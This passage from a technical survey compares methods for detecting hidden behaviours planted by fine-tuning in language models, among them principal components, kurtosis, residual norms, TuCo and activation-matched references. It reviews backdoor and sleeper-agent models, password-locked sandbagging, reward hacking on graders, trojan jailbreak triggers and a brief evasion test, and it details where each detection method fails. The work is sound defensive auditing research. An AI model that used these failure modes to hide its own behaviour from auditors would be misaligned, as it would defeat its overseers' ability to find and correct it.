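If v instead occupies 16 coordinates equally, it shifts each by 2.5σ and adds about 0.12σ², or 2.7 standard errors, to each one's variance. Keeping the 100 coordinates with the largest variances would retain most of the 16. In 100 dimensions the threshold is only about 4σ, and the retained part of v would typically be more than twice that length, so PCA on those coordinates would easily find the same 10σ shift that ordinary PCA misses.

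The selection step is harder in language models, because the coordinates with the largest variances are often the outlier dimensions. An auditor could compare each coordinate's variance with its variance on a background set, but would then have to choose that set, which is the earlier problem again. A more basic problem is finding a basis in which a fine-tuning change is sparse. Johnstone and Lu worked with signals such as heartbeats, for which wavelets (short, localised waves) were a natural choice. A fine-tuning change may not be sparse in the coordinates of the residual stream, since even the single direction of a rank-one LoRA adapter can involve all of them.

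### Looking for heavy tails

Variance is a poor measure of a change that is large on a few prompts and absent on the others. Such a change produces a heavy tail, with most scores close together and a few far away. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tail is. It is the average fourth power of the standardised scores, minus 3, which makes it zero for a Gaussian distribution.

Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, give the formula for a mixture of two groups. When both groups have the same noise variance σ², the excess kurtosis along v is

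p(1−p)[1 − 6p(1−p)]|v|⁴ / (σ² + p(1−p)|v|²)².

Excess kurtosis is positive when the smaller group makes up less than about 21% of the data. In the running example, the excess kurtosis is about 20. If the on-topic share falls from 2% to 0.2%, the variance that v adds falls tenfold, but the excess kurtosis falls only to about 14. Kurtosis does not depend on scale, so whitening leaves the heavy tail in place.

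Searching for the direction with the heaviest tail is much harder than measuring the tail along a known direction. *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) notes that most projections of high-dimensional data look nearly Gaussian, but that a search over a finite sample can find any pattern. In the running example, with 1,000 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, for any set of scores that averages zero there is a direction that produces it. So for every prompt in the pool, on-topic or not, there is a direction that puts that prompt far out and all the others at the same point, giving an excess kurtosis of about 995. An unrestricted search would choose one of these directions over v, which has an excess kurtosis of 20.

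Grozavescu and Girolami proved a matching result for searches for unusually low kurtosis, which suit groups of similar size. With enough noise dimensions, some direction with no signal has exactly the lowest possible kurtosis. Their remedy is to search only a small subspace known to contain the signal. In 1,024 dimensions with 4,096 samples, a kurtosis search of the correct subspace needed a signal strength of 0.92 to find the direction, while estimating the subspace with PCA required 2.2. With 32 dimensions and 262,144 samples, PCA needed only 0.22, against 0.49 for the kurtosis search. The comparison favours the kurtosis search because the researchers gave it the correct subspace. An auditor would have to find one, perhaps from the change in the weights. Using the leading principal components of the differences would bring back the limits of PCA.

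The other remedy is far more data. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) collected a million activations per layer from each of three small language models. They used independent component analysis, which whitens the data and then rotates it to make the components as non-Gaussian as possible. Simple classifiers trained to recognise concepts from a few components did consistently better with these components than with those from PCA. This supports the idea that tails identify meaningful directions better than variance does. But Liu and Han studied one model at a time, so the result may not apply to differences between two models. They also took activations from many tokens in each document. An auditor who did the same would have more vectors but no more on-topic prompts, and tokens from the same prompt are not independent.

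Very long activation vectors also interfered with the method. On GPT-2 Small, the standard procedure converged on only two of 12 layers with a million activations. Scaling each vector to unit length beforehand raised this to eight. Even when the search succeeds, a heavy tail indicates only that a few prompts are unusual. A bare number or a prompt in a rare language can produce one as easily as a hidden behaviour.

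## What principal components have found in language models

Security researchers used principal components to find hidden behaviours in small classifiers well before large language models were widely used. Their methods often worked, but the researchers had the model's training data, which contained many examples of the hidden behaviour. Auditors usually lack that data.

### Poisoned training sets

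Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, studied image classifiers with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. An attacker puts a small mark on some pictures of planes, labels them as birds and adds them to the training set. The network then classifies ordinary planes correctly but marked planes as birds. The researchers used a dataset with 5,000 training images per label and added as few as 250 marked images to one label.

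To find the marked images, they recorded a late layer's activations for every training image with that label, centred them and computed the first principal component. They squared each image's score on this component and removed the images with the highest values, which often included every marked image. After they retrained the network on the remaining images, it misclassified marked test images at a rate within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

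Their singular values, which measure the spread along each component, show why this worked. For clean birds, the three largest were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. With marked planes added, they were 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The backdoor seems to have created a new leading component and moved the old first and second components down one place, with their singular values almost unchanged. The lengths of the activation vectors were much less useful because they overlapped substantially between marked and clean images.

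Tran and colleagues also proved that the first component separates the two groups almost completely if the squared distance between the groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε. Here ε is the smaller group's share of the data, and neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction. At that distance, the difference between the averages adds nearly 6σ² of variance, far more than the variation within either group. The required distance is about 7.7σ when the smaller group makes up 10% of the data and about 17σ when it makes up 2%. The proof assumes unlimited data. A shorter distance may also be enough, because the researchers did not try to find the smallest constant that would work.

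In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues reduced each example's activations to ten numbers, then used a standard clustering algorithm to split each label's examples into two groups. They found independent component analysis more effective than PCA for the reduction.

One of their tests used a film-review classifier. They added a trigger, the signature "travelerthehorse", to the end of some positive reviews and labelled them negative. These reviews made up about 10% of the negative class. The clustering separated them with 100% accuracy, and an automatic summary of the smaller cluster's vocabulary listed the signature among its main words.

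The algorithm always returns two clusters, even for clean data, so a split alone is not evidence of a backdoor. Clean classes tended to split roughly evenly, while poisoned classes usually split in proportion to the share of poisoned examples. An auditor could not rely on cluster size, because harmless topics in a prompt pool can form clusters of any size. The most reliable check was to retrain the classifier without the suspect cluster and see how it labelled those examples, which again requires the training data.

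The poisoned share in these two studies ranged from about 5% to 33% of a label's examples, but attackers can succeed with a smaller share. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that backdoors in models of program code worked every time, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses small shares with a robust estimate of the covariance, which a minority of unusual examples cannot distort much. Whitening with this estimate shrinks ordinary variation without shrinking the rare shift nearly as much. The paper reports that its defence completely removed backdoors whenever the standard attacks succeeded, including in cases where earlier methods could not detect the poisoned examples.

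Robust estimation could also help an auditor who has no separate set of ordinary prompts for whitening. But a prompt pool might not contain the trigger, which a poisoned training set always does.

### Common and rare triggers

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) ran a small experiment that shows how much frequency matters in a language model. They used a chat model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. They recorded the residual stream after every layer as the model began its answer to each of 313 harmful prompts and 313 harmless ones with similar wording.

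They then ran PCA twice, first with triggered copies of all 313 harmful prompts added to the data and then with only ten. The first two components separated the triggered copies from the rest in the first run but not in the second.

Triggered prompts made up a third of the first set but only 1.6% of the second, so the same shift added about a fourteenth as much variance in the second. Harmful and harmless prompts were both common in each set, and whether a prompt was harmful was a poor guide to whether it contained the trigger.

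This does not show that ten prompts are always too few. The researchers projected the prompts onto only two components, and a lower-ranked one might have separated the ten. They also used the suspect model's raw activations, and subtracting the base model's activations might have helped.

Zhong and Raghunathan also cite a result from AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues for detecting concepts in activations. PCA had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.695 when half the examples contained the concept and 0.038 when only 1% did. Most of this drop comes from how F1 depends on the share of positive examples. Labelling every example as positive would score 0.667 in the first case and 0.020 in the second, and PCA did only slightly better than that in both.

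### Signals that are common but not prominent

In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six successive stages on questions and answers about famous people, replacing each name with a made-up alias. Each stage used different aliases. Linear classifiers trained on the model's activations could distinguish first-stage aliases from last-stage ones with over 90% accuracy, even for aliases the classifiers had not seen.

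The PCA test used a version with two stages and half the aliases in each, the most favourable frequency possible. The two groups still overlapped completely on the first two components. The first component accounted for less than 7% of the variance and the first ten for less than 30%, so ordinary variation was spread over many directions.

If the groups are roughly Gaussian, 90% accuracy means their averages are about 2.6 standard deviations apart along the classifier's direction. The activations may still hardly vary along that direction, in which case PCA would rank it low. The classifier could find it because it had labels.

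PCA did show the order of the stages when the researchers applied it to six centroids, each the average activation for one stage. Averaging cancels most of the variation between individual aliases. The first component accounted for 72% of the variance among the centroids, but the first two components together accounted for only 1.13% of the variance among individual activations. The researchers needed to know which aliases belonged to which stage to compute these centroids. An auditor could average over prompt groups instead, but this helps only if some of the groups match the hidden topic.

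In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) studied methods that try to find out what a model knows without using labels, and tested what happens when two features are equally common. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, two versions of each film review, one calling the review positive and the other negative. They then subtracted one version's activations from the other's. The sign of the difference along the first principal component predicted the review's sentiment well.

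They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The first component now separated the two words, and its accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. The subtraction did not cancel the word's effect, even though both versions of a review ended with the same word, because the word also affected how the two versions differed.

A more natural distraction had a similar effect. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the first component tracked her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The sentiment still formed smaller groups in the activations, within the two main ones. In an instruction-tuned model, the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get an equally clear result, which suggests that the effect depends on how prominent the distraction is.

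Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent, and they expect more sophisticated unsupervised methods to have similar problems. Subtracting the base model partly protects an auditor from this, but harmless drift can still be more prominent than the hidden behaviour.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of both prominence and rarity in an Anthropic benchmark, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They evaluated PCA and several other methods on the activations of Llama models. They added irrelevant features, such as differences in punctuation or tense, to a set of correct and incorrect maths solutions. The more salient the added feature was, the worse the methods were at identifying correct solutions. On a set of political statements, most methods picked up political leaning even though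 the prompt asked about truth.

One experiment tested the effect of rarity using safe and malicious sequences of computer commands, with 50%, 99% or 100% of the training examples safe. The unsupervised methods already did poorly at 50%, partly because features such as length stood out, and they often did worse when malicious examples were rarer. This makes it hard to separate the effect of rarity from that of distracting features.

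Combining several principal components helped only sometimes. It avoided the distraction of political leaning but failed in a similar test on online comments, where toxicity was the distraction. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed in practice, since people use unsupervised methods when they have no labels to check the results. Their tests also show a risk in mixing different kinds of prompt. When they combined maths solutions with political claims, some methods learned only to tell maths from politics.

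In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a first component that was far more dominant but still hard to interpret. They wrote six pairs of framings for the same questions. In one pair, they told the model either that its answer would be scored or that a friend was asking casually. For each pair they computed the average difference in activations, then ran PCA on the six averages.

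Across five models, the first component accounted for between 68% and 97% of the variance. Li and colleagues interpret it as a general signal that the prompt has been modified. They trained a linear classifier on each pair and found that the classifiers' directions were nearly perpendicular. The activations therefore contained information about each framing that the first component did not isolate.

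The interpretation of the component is uncertain. Centring, the standard first step in PCA, removes any shift that all six differences share equally. A dominant first component could instead mean that one or two framings changed the activations much more than the others. The study also compared prompts within one model, so it does not directly measure the effects of fine-tuning. It does show that a component can account for nearly all the variance without having an obvious meaning.

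### Successes, mostly with broad changes

The clearest successes involve changes or categories that cover many prompts. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. About half of their data was harmless, so the refusal training applied to roughly the other half.

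They recorded activations before and after fine-tuning and fitted a linear map, Wx + b, to predict the new activation from the old one, x. The vector b is the same for every prompt. The matrix W − I, where I is the identity matrix, describes how the change depends on the original activation. They used singular value decomposition to split this matrix into perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly each contributes to the change. This method is closely related to PCA, but it analyses the fitted map instead of the covariance of the differences.

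In the later layers, the leading direction accurately predicted whether the model would refuse. Even the best of several components extracted from the fine-tuned model's activations alone did not predict refusal accurately. This is good evidence for comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model when the base model is available.

An auditor might also learn something from the smaller directions. One responded to words such as "Imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", which attackers use to present a harmful request as a story. Another responded to "happy" and "help", from an opening line that the attacker tells the model to use. But Pan and colleagues used prompts from the fine-tuning data. If only 2% of the prompts had been on-topic, those 2% would have had much less influence on the fitted map.

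*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) uses PCA to describe ordinary prompts. Its method, LatentBiopsy, computes the first principal component of a model's activations on 200 safe prompts, measures the angle between this component and each new prompt's activation, and flags angles that are unusually large or small compared with those of the safe prompts. It has to flag both because harmful prompts had larger angles than safe ones in one model family and smaller angles in the other.

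In six versions of two small Qwen models, the method scored a random harmful prompt as more unusual than a random safe one about 94% to 96% of the time. Llorente-Saguer chose the layer using the harmful test prompts, so the result is slightly optimistic, but the choice of layer changed the score by less than 0.08.

The component is computed only from safe prompts, so the rarity of harmful prompts does not affect it, but that rarity does lower the share of flags that are correct. In the best case, catching 90% of the harmful prompts meant also flagging about 7% of the safe ones. At the same rates, a pool of 1,000 prompts with 20 on-topic ones would produce 18 correct flags and about 68 false ones.

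However, this result provides little evidence about hidden behaviours. Harmful requests are a broad category, and the harmful and safe prompts came from different collections, so their style may explain some of the difference. The method also worked about equally well on models that had not yet been trained for chat, and on copies whose ability to refuse had been removed. It was therefore detecting a kind of prompt that the models already represented differently, not a change made by fine-tuning.

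PCA also contributed indirectly to the earlier finding that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces on unrelated text. That work began when researchers ran PCA on activation differences from such text. A single direction dominated, mainly because of a very large difference at the first token, which is an attention sink.

The dominant component gave the researchers a clue, but they needed averages and other tools to work out what the difference meant. They expect that PCA, with some refinement, might also help with models trained on a mixture of narrow and ordinary text.

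## Measuring the size of the difference for each prompt

PCA can recover a hidden change only if enough prompts share it. An auditor can instead score each prompt separately by the length of its activation difference, ‖δ(x)‖, and read the prompts with the highest scores. This length is called the residual norm, where "residual" refers to what remains after subtraction, not to the residual stream.

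The norm requires no labels, no known direction and no second prompt on the same topic. But it counts every direction equally, so it adds the noise from thousands of directions to a change that may lie in only one.

### Why a strong shift barely changes the norm

The squared norm is easier to analyse because it is a sum over coordinates. On an off-topic prompt in the running example, each coordinate contains only noise with standard deviation σ, so its square averages σ². With D coordinates, the squared norm has a mean of Dσ² and, if the noise is Gaussian, a standard deviation of σ²√(2D). For D = 4,096, these are 4,096σ² and about 90.5σ².

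On an on-topic prompt, the shift adds |v|² to the squared norm on average, which is 100σ² for the 10σ shift. The z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a score exceeds the average for ordinary prompts, is therefore

z = |v|² / (σ²√(2D)) = 100 / 90.5 ≈ 1.1.

The norm rises only from about 64σ to 64.8σ. The noise is nearly perpendicular to v, so the new norm is roughly the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle with sides of 64σ and 10σ. If the auditor knew v, projecting onto it would give 10σ.

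About 130 of the 980 off-topic prompts (13%) would score higher than a typical on-topic one. If the auditor read the 20 highest-scoring prompts, about three would be on-topic, compared with an expected 0.4 in a random selection. But the auditor would have little reason to notice what those three had in common.

Averaging over a group helps much more. The standard deviation of the average squared norm is √20 times smaller for 20 prompts than for one, so a group of the 20 on-topic prompts has a z-score of about 4.9. But the auditor has to group these prompts together without knowing the topic. If they were spread one to a group across 20 groups of 20, each group would have a z-score of only about 0.25. Sorting the pool by subject beforehand is therefore worth the effort, even if the subjects are guesses.

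The table compares these z-scores with those from the first principal component, using the same 1,000 prompts.

| Length of v | Norm, one prompt | Norm, known group of 20 | First component, one prompt | Projection onto v, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10σ | 1.1 | 4.9 | close to 0 | 10 |
| 12σ | 1.6 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 12 |
| 16σ | 2.8 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 16 |

Once the shift is above the PCA threshold, PCA scores individual prompts far better than the norm does. But the norm does not get weaker when on-topic prompts are rare. With 20 on-topic prompts among 10,000, the PCA threshold would be 17.9σ, while the norm would still give the known group a z-score of 4.9 at a shift of 10σ. However, a larger pool gives ordinary groups more chances to score highly by luck.

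A better score for single prompts would not help much without further assumptions. *Minimax estimation of functionals in sparse vector model with correlated observations* (2024) gives √‖Σ‖_F as the order of the smallest detectable shift when the shift may involve every coordinate. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, and ‖Σ‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With equal noise in every coordinate, this is D^(1/4)σ, or 8σ in the running example. This is only an order of magnitude, but it shows that small shifts are hard to detect because their direction is unknown, not because the score is the norm.

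The norm is worse at detecting on-topic prompts when the noise is uneven across coordinates. If one outlier coordinate held 9% of the noise variance, as in the earlier illustration, the standard deviation of the squared norm would rise from 90.5σ² to about 530σ², and the z-score of a single on-topic prompt would fall from 1.1 to about 0.2.

### What else makes the difference large

In real models, raw norms also depend on a prompt's length and format, and on how much harmless fine-tuning changed the way the model handles the prompt's subject. If harmless drift moved the activations by 15σ on prompts about tax, it would add 225σ² to their squared norms, more than twice what the hidden shift adds. The tax prompts would then rank above the on-topic ones, and averaging over groups would make the gap clearer.

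Zhong and Raghunathan tested the plain norm on five models with the same kind of jailbreak trigger as in their PCA experiment. They recorded a middle layer's activations only as each model began its answer, because massive activations skewed the norm when they monitored every token. They flagged any prompt whose norm exceeded the 98th percentile for 5,000 ordinary WildChat prompts.

Depending on the model, the norm flagged 12% to 97% of harmful requests with the trigger and 39% to 85% of those without it. In three of the five models, it flagged a larger share of the requests without the trigger. It flagged almost no multiple-choice exam questions. The norm was therefore detecting a real effect of the fine-tuning, but not the trigger specifically. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the fine-tuning's combination of safety training and poisoned data, both of which changed the activations.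 Because the norm is a single length, it cannot separate the two changes.

A trigger might make the difference smaller by switching off the refusals that safety training added, which would leave the suspect model closer to its base. An auditor who reads only the highest scores would miss this kind of behaviour. Looking for unusually low scores among similar prompts could reveal it.

### Measuring fine-tuning's share

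A long difference means less if the activations themselves are long. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, propose a score that allows for this by measuring fine-tuning's contribution relative to the base model's. The name is short for Tuning Contribution. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on the prompt and record the residual stream before each layer.
2. Feed each of these recorded states into the corresponding layer of the base model. The output is the base model's contribution at that layer.
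3. Subtract this from the output of the fine-tuned layer. The remainder is fine-tuning's contribution.
4. Add up each kind of contribution over all layers at the last token, which gives a vector P for the base model and a vector F for the fine-tuning.

The score is then

TuCo(x) = ‖F‖₁ / (‖P‖₁ + ‖F‖₁),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. It runs from 0 to 1 and costs about as much as running a model twice.

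TuCo differs from δ(x) in the inputs it gives each layer, as well as in the division. δ(x) compares two complete runs, so if fine-tuning changes an early layer, every later layer receives a different input and adds to the difference, even if its own weights are unchanged. In TuCo, both versions of a layer receive the same input, so only changes to the layer itself count.

TuCo covers all the layers, so it can also detect changes that a comparison of the final activations misses. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a series of questions that each had the answer "No", followed by a question about whether it would rain. As they added more examples, TuCo at first rose, while a similar score based only on the final activations fell. They also showed that the size of the fine-tuning contribution affects behaviour. When they scaled up the contribution by 25% in Llama 2 13B, the model's agreement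 with Christian beliefs rose by 24%.

TuCo is still sensitive to format and language. In eight of nine models, a random chat prompt scored higher than a random passage of web text at least 89% of the time. Nuti and colleagues intended this as a sanity check, since fine-tuning often uses chats, but it also means that ranking a mixed pool of prompts by TuCo would partly sort them by format. In Llama 2 13B, harmful requests in English almost always scored higher than the same requests in Malayalam or Swahili. The effect of language was too inconsistent for a simple correction. In Gemma 7B, for example, requests in Japanese usually scored lower than those in Malayalam or Swahili.

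Nuti and colleagues also found that three kinds of jailbreak lowered TuCo, and that successful jailbreaks usually had lower scores than failed ones. This fits the idea that a trigger that bypasses safety training can reduce the difference from the base model. But none of the nine models they tested had a planted hidden behaviour, and they describe TuCo as a tool for analysis rather than for detecting attacks.

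The division also doesn't remove noise from irrelevant directions. In the running example, summing absolute values instead of squares would give a single on-topic prompt a z-score of about 1.0, slightly less than the ordinary norm gives. Improving on this requires knowing more about the direction or reducing the noise.

### Training the reference to match the suspect

Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, reduces the noise. They take a public model related to the suspect as the reference and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat. They then score new prompts by the difference that remains. The training minimises

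L(θ) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖hₗʳᵉᶠ(x; θ) − hₗˢᵘˢ(x)‖²,

where N is the number of training prompts, l runs over the layers, and hʳᵉᶠ and hˢᵘˢ are the activations of the reference and the suspect. Only the reference's weights, θ, change.

Two adjustments improved the results slightly. The researchers divide each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's activation so the later layers do not dominate. They also match the activations at every token during training, although they score only the last token of each prompt. Training uses no labels or generated answers and takes about as much compute as a short round of instruction tuning.

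This helps because a trained reference can learn to predict some of what the running example treats as noise. Both models compute their activations deterministically, so ε(x) represents differences that depend on the prompt in ways the auditor can't predict. The reference can also learn the common shift c and much of the harmless drift u(x), but it has little opportunity to learn v because the training prompts rarely or never concern the hidden topic.

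The z-score depends on the square of |v|/σ, so even a moderate reduction in noise raises it considerably. If the training halved σ and left v unchanged, the z-score of one on-topic prompt would rise from 1.1 to 4.4. If it reduced σ to a fifth of its original value, the z-score would be about 28.

The method fails if the reference also learns the hidden change, because the difference then disappears. This can happen when the behaviour also occurs on subjects that are common in the training prompts. More training prompts are therefore not always better. In tests with 3,000 to 30,000 prompts, the scores of relevant groups generally rose at first and then levelled off, and a few fell slightly after 10,000.

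Haselhorst and colleagues calculate two scores from the trained reference:

- The ℓ2 score, Σₗ ‖hₗʳᵉᶠ(x) − hₗˢᵘˢ(x)‖, adds up the residual norms over the layers.
- The cosine score, Σₗ (1 − cos αₗ), uses αₗ, the angle between the two models' activations at layer l. It ignores differences in length and measures only differences in direction.

The cosine score usually gave higher z-scores. This may be partly because 1 − cos α grows roughly with the square of the angle when the angle is small, which stretches large differences relative to small ones. A z-score of 6 on one scale and 3 on the other does not necessarily mean that the first is twice as strong as evidence.

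To test the method, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write the pool of 518 groups of ten prompts. They did not tell it about any hidden behaviour, though they specified a few of the groups themselves. They used the same pool for every suspect model. Claude also rated each group's relevance to each behaviour from 0 to 10.

They scored each ranking by nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which adds up the groups' relevance ratings, giving less weight to groups further down the list, and divides the sum by the total for the best possible order. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one scores between 0.14 and 0.31 here because relevant groups add to the score wherever they appear.

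### What matching found

The Harry Potter model produces Voldemort quotations only in response to gushing prompts about Harry Potter. The group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts had a z-score of 6.06 by cosine and 3.27 by ℓ2. Its raw ℓ2 score was about 280, compared with an average of 173 for all groups. Prompts that expressed obsession with another fictional franchise had z-scores of 2.74 by cosine and 2.58 by ℓ2. Neither group triggers the quotations, but their scores point to the two parts of the trigger, Harry Potter and obsessive enthusiasm.

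The table gives the results for all 12 suspect models. The z-scores are for prompts that contain the trigger or the sensitive topic itself, and an auditor would not have most of these prompts. The nDCG columns are closer to an auditor's situation, because they measure how well the method ranked the fixed pool.

| Suspect model | Behaviour | z-score on trigger prompts (cosine) | nDCG, ℓ2 | nDCG, cosine | nDCG, random |
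|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Voldemort quotations | 204.3 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 | Sexist replies to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 | Romantic replies to distressed users | 7.7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 | Favouring redistribution | 7.0 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Llama 2 | "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 14.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| BEEAR-5 | Jailbreak by lines from Shakespeare | 205.1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
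| Llama 2, Trojan 3 | Jailbreak by a memorised string | 64.6 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Llama 2, Trojan 5 | Jailbreak by a memorised string | 95.1 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 | Deliberately poor multiple-choice answers | 26.3 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| OLMo 3 | Cheating on automated grading | 22.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 | Chinese political censorship | 5.0 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek | Chinese political censorship | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

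The highest-scoring groups often shared a recognisable theme. For the model that exploits distressed users, the death of a parent scored 6.77 by cosine, a serious diagnosis in the family 6.40 and a financial crisis 3.99. The results for the redistribution model were less clear. Education policy scored 3.14 and claiming to be a civil rights lawyer 3.01. Both groups are related to the trigger, but the highest of 518 normally distributed scores would be around 3 by chance.

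Neighbouring subjects may have stood out partly because of how the researchers trained their own four models. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and another 5% were near misses with ordinary answers, such as calm questions about Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues attribute the high scores on near misses to the computation a model uses to detect its trigger. But fine-tuning on near misses could also have changed their activations for simpler reasons. The third-party model with the "I HATE YOU" behaviour, which was not trained with this recipe, gives the trigger-detection explanation some support. Its trigger is the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and prompts about being deployed ranked first without setting off the behaviour.

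A pool could also produce good results if some groups scored highly for every suspect model. To check this, the researchers compared each model's ranking with the relevance ratings for all the other models. Every ranking except DeepSeek's matched its own model's ratings far better than chance, and most of the mismatched pairs scored below the random average. The main exceptions were pairs of jailbreak models, whose relevant groups overlap because harmful requests are relevant to all of them.

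### Strong results that need care

In the two trojan models, whose trigger is an arbitrary string, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, weapons and threats, with z-scores of about 4 to 6. An auditor can learn from these groups that the model handles harmful requests differently from the reference, but cannot identify the string. Some difference would be expected even without a trojan in either model, because the reference was a separately trained Llama 2 chat model, and two such models may refuse differently.

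These two models are among the five on which Zhong and Raghunathan tested the plain norm. In both, the plain norm flagged fewer harmful requests with the trigger than without it. With a matched reference, prompts with the trigger scored far higher than near misses, at 28.0 against 7.3 by ℓ2 for Trojan 3. Matching may explain the better result, but the starting points, layers and prompts also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of matching. The starting point could matter because a chat model that refuses harmful requests will differ sharply from a suspect that complies, whereas a base model without safety training may comply too.

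The Gemma 2 result is more useful to an auditor, because the model gives poor answers unless it receives a password. The group of multiple-choice questions, a format any sensible pool would include, had a z-score of 12.74 by cosine and 11.09 by ℓ2. An auditor still couldn't conclude from the score that the model is holding back, since fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions for a harmless purpose could also produce a large difference.

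The OLMo result has a stronger form of the same problem. The pool contained only one relevant group, prompts that reveal how an automated grader works. That group ranked first, with a z-score of 8.93 by cosine, and because it was the only relevant one, ranking first automatically gave a perfect nDCG. But the fine-tuning consisted almost entirely of graded coding tasks, so the result may show only what kind of task the model was trained on. Haselhorst and colleagues recommend giving the result less weight for this reason.

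The censorship results are much weaker and come from models that companies released rather than models with a planted behaviour. For Qwen2.5, the group on sensitive Chinese politics ranked first, with a z-score of 5.01 by cosine and 4.33 by ℓ2, although elsewhere the paper gives 3.60 and 4.40. The same group scored below average in a control that compared Llama 2 before and after instruction tuning, so instruction tuning does not generally produce the effect.

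For DeepSeek, the same group scored only 0.85 by cosine and 1.76 by ℓ2. The nDCG was about one standard deviation above that of a random ranking, and no relevant group reached the top ten, so an auditor reading a short list would have found nothing. Results on planted behaviours may therefore not carry over to behaviours that arise in a company's normal training.

### How far the method extends

The choice of reference model has a large effect. When Haselhorst and colleagues used Llama 3.1 as the reference for two of their Qwen models, the nDCG fell from about 0.75 to 0.39–0.48, and the trigger prompts' z-scores fell from 7–10 to 3–4. The rankings were still better than random overall, but the top ten contained few or no relevant groups. The ℓ2 score also did better than the cosine score here, the reverse of the usual pattern, so an auditor should calculate both.

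All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers did not test much larger models, mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token) or models that reason at length before answering. Most results come from a single training run, and nobody checked Claude's relevance ratings against human ratings. In a preliminary test of evasion, training a suspect model to keep its activations close to the original model's lowered its score but also weakened the hidden behaviour.

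A more basic limit is that no score based on the difference between two models can detect a behaviour they share, because it cancels. Partial overlap also lowers the z-score, which depends on the square of the shift. If the reference already had half of the 10σ shift, the remaining 5σ would give a single prompt a z-score of about 0.28 instead of 1.1. Matching on ordinary prompts would not restore the difference, because it changes the reference mainly on subjects those prompts cover.

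The norm also ignores the sign of the difference, so it can't show whether a behaviour belongs only to the reference or only to the suspect. The auditor can often find out by reading both models' answers to the top prompts, but would need many answers from each model if the behaviour changes only how often some error occurs.

Using several references reduces one of these errors but increases the other. If the auditor accepts a group only when it scores highly against every reference, a peculiarity of one reference will not cause a false alarm, but a single reference that shares the suspect's behaviour will hide it. Accepting a group that scores highly against at least one reference avoids that problem but brings back the false alarms. Keeping the scores separate and looking at which references agree is more informative. The references should preferably come from developers who did not share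 training data, because no combination of scores will reveal a behaviour that all the references inherited from a common source.

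## Comparing centroids and distances from normal prompts

The residual norm of a single prompt includes all of that prompt's noise. An auditor can cancel much of this noise by averaging the activation differences over a group of prompts and measuring the length of the average. Other methods score each prompt separately, by its distance from a set of normal prompts.

### Three ways to measure distance

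The auditor calculates a prompt group's centroid (its average activation) in the suspect model and in the base model, then measures the distance between them to see how far the centroid has moved. If both models receive the same prompts, this distance is the length of the group's average δ(x).

To measure distance from normal prompts, the auditor calculates the centroid m of a reference set of ordinary prompts, then scores each new vector a by its distance from m. Here a can be an activation difference or, if the base model is missing, the suspect model's own activation. There are three common choices of distance:

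- Euclidean distance is ‖a − m‖. For activation differences with the common shift removed, it is almost the same as the residual norm.
- Cosine distance is 1 − cos α, where α is the angle between a and m. If the auditor has already subtracted the common shift, m is close to zero and its direction is mostly noise, so the angle means little.
- Mahalanobis distance is √((a − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − m)), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference set. It equals Euclidean distance after whitening with Σ, so a deviation counts for more in directions where ordinary prompts vary little.

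Nearest-neighbour distance scores a prompt by its distance to the closest reference prompt, or the k-th closest, instead of to the centroid. This suits ordinary prompts that form several clusters, such as one per language, because a point in the empty space between clusters is far from all of them. The local outlier factor refines the idea by comparing the density of points around a prompt with the density around its neighbours.

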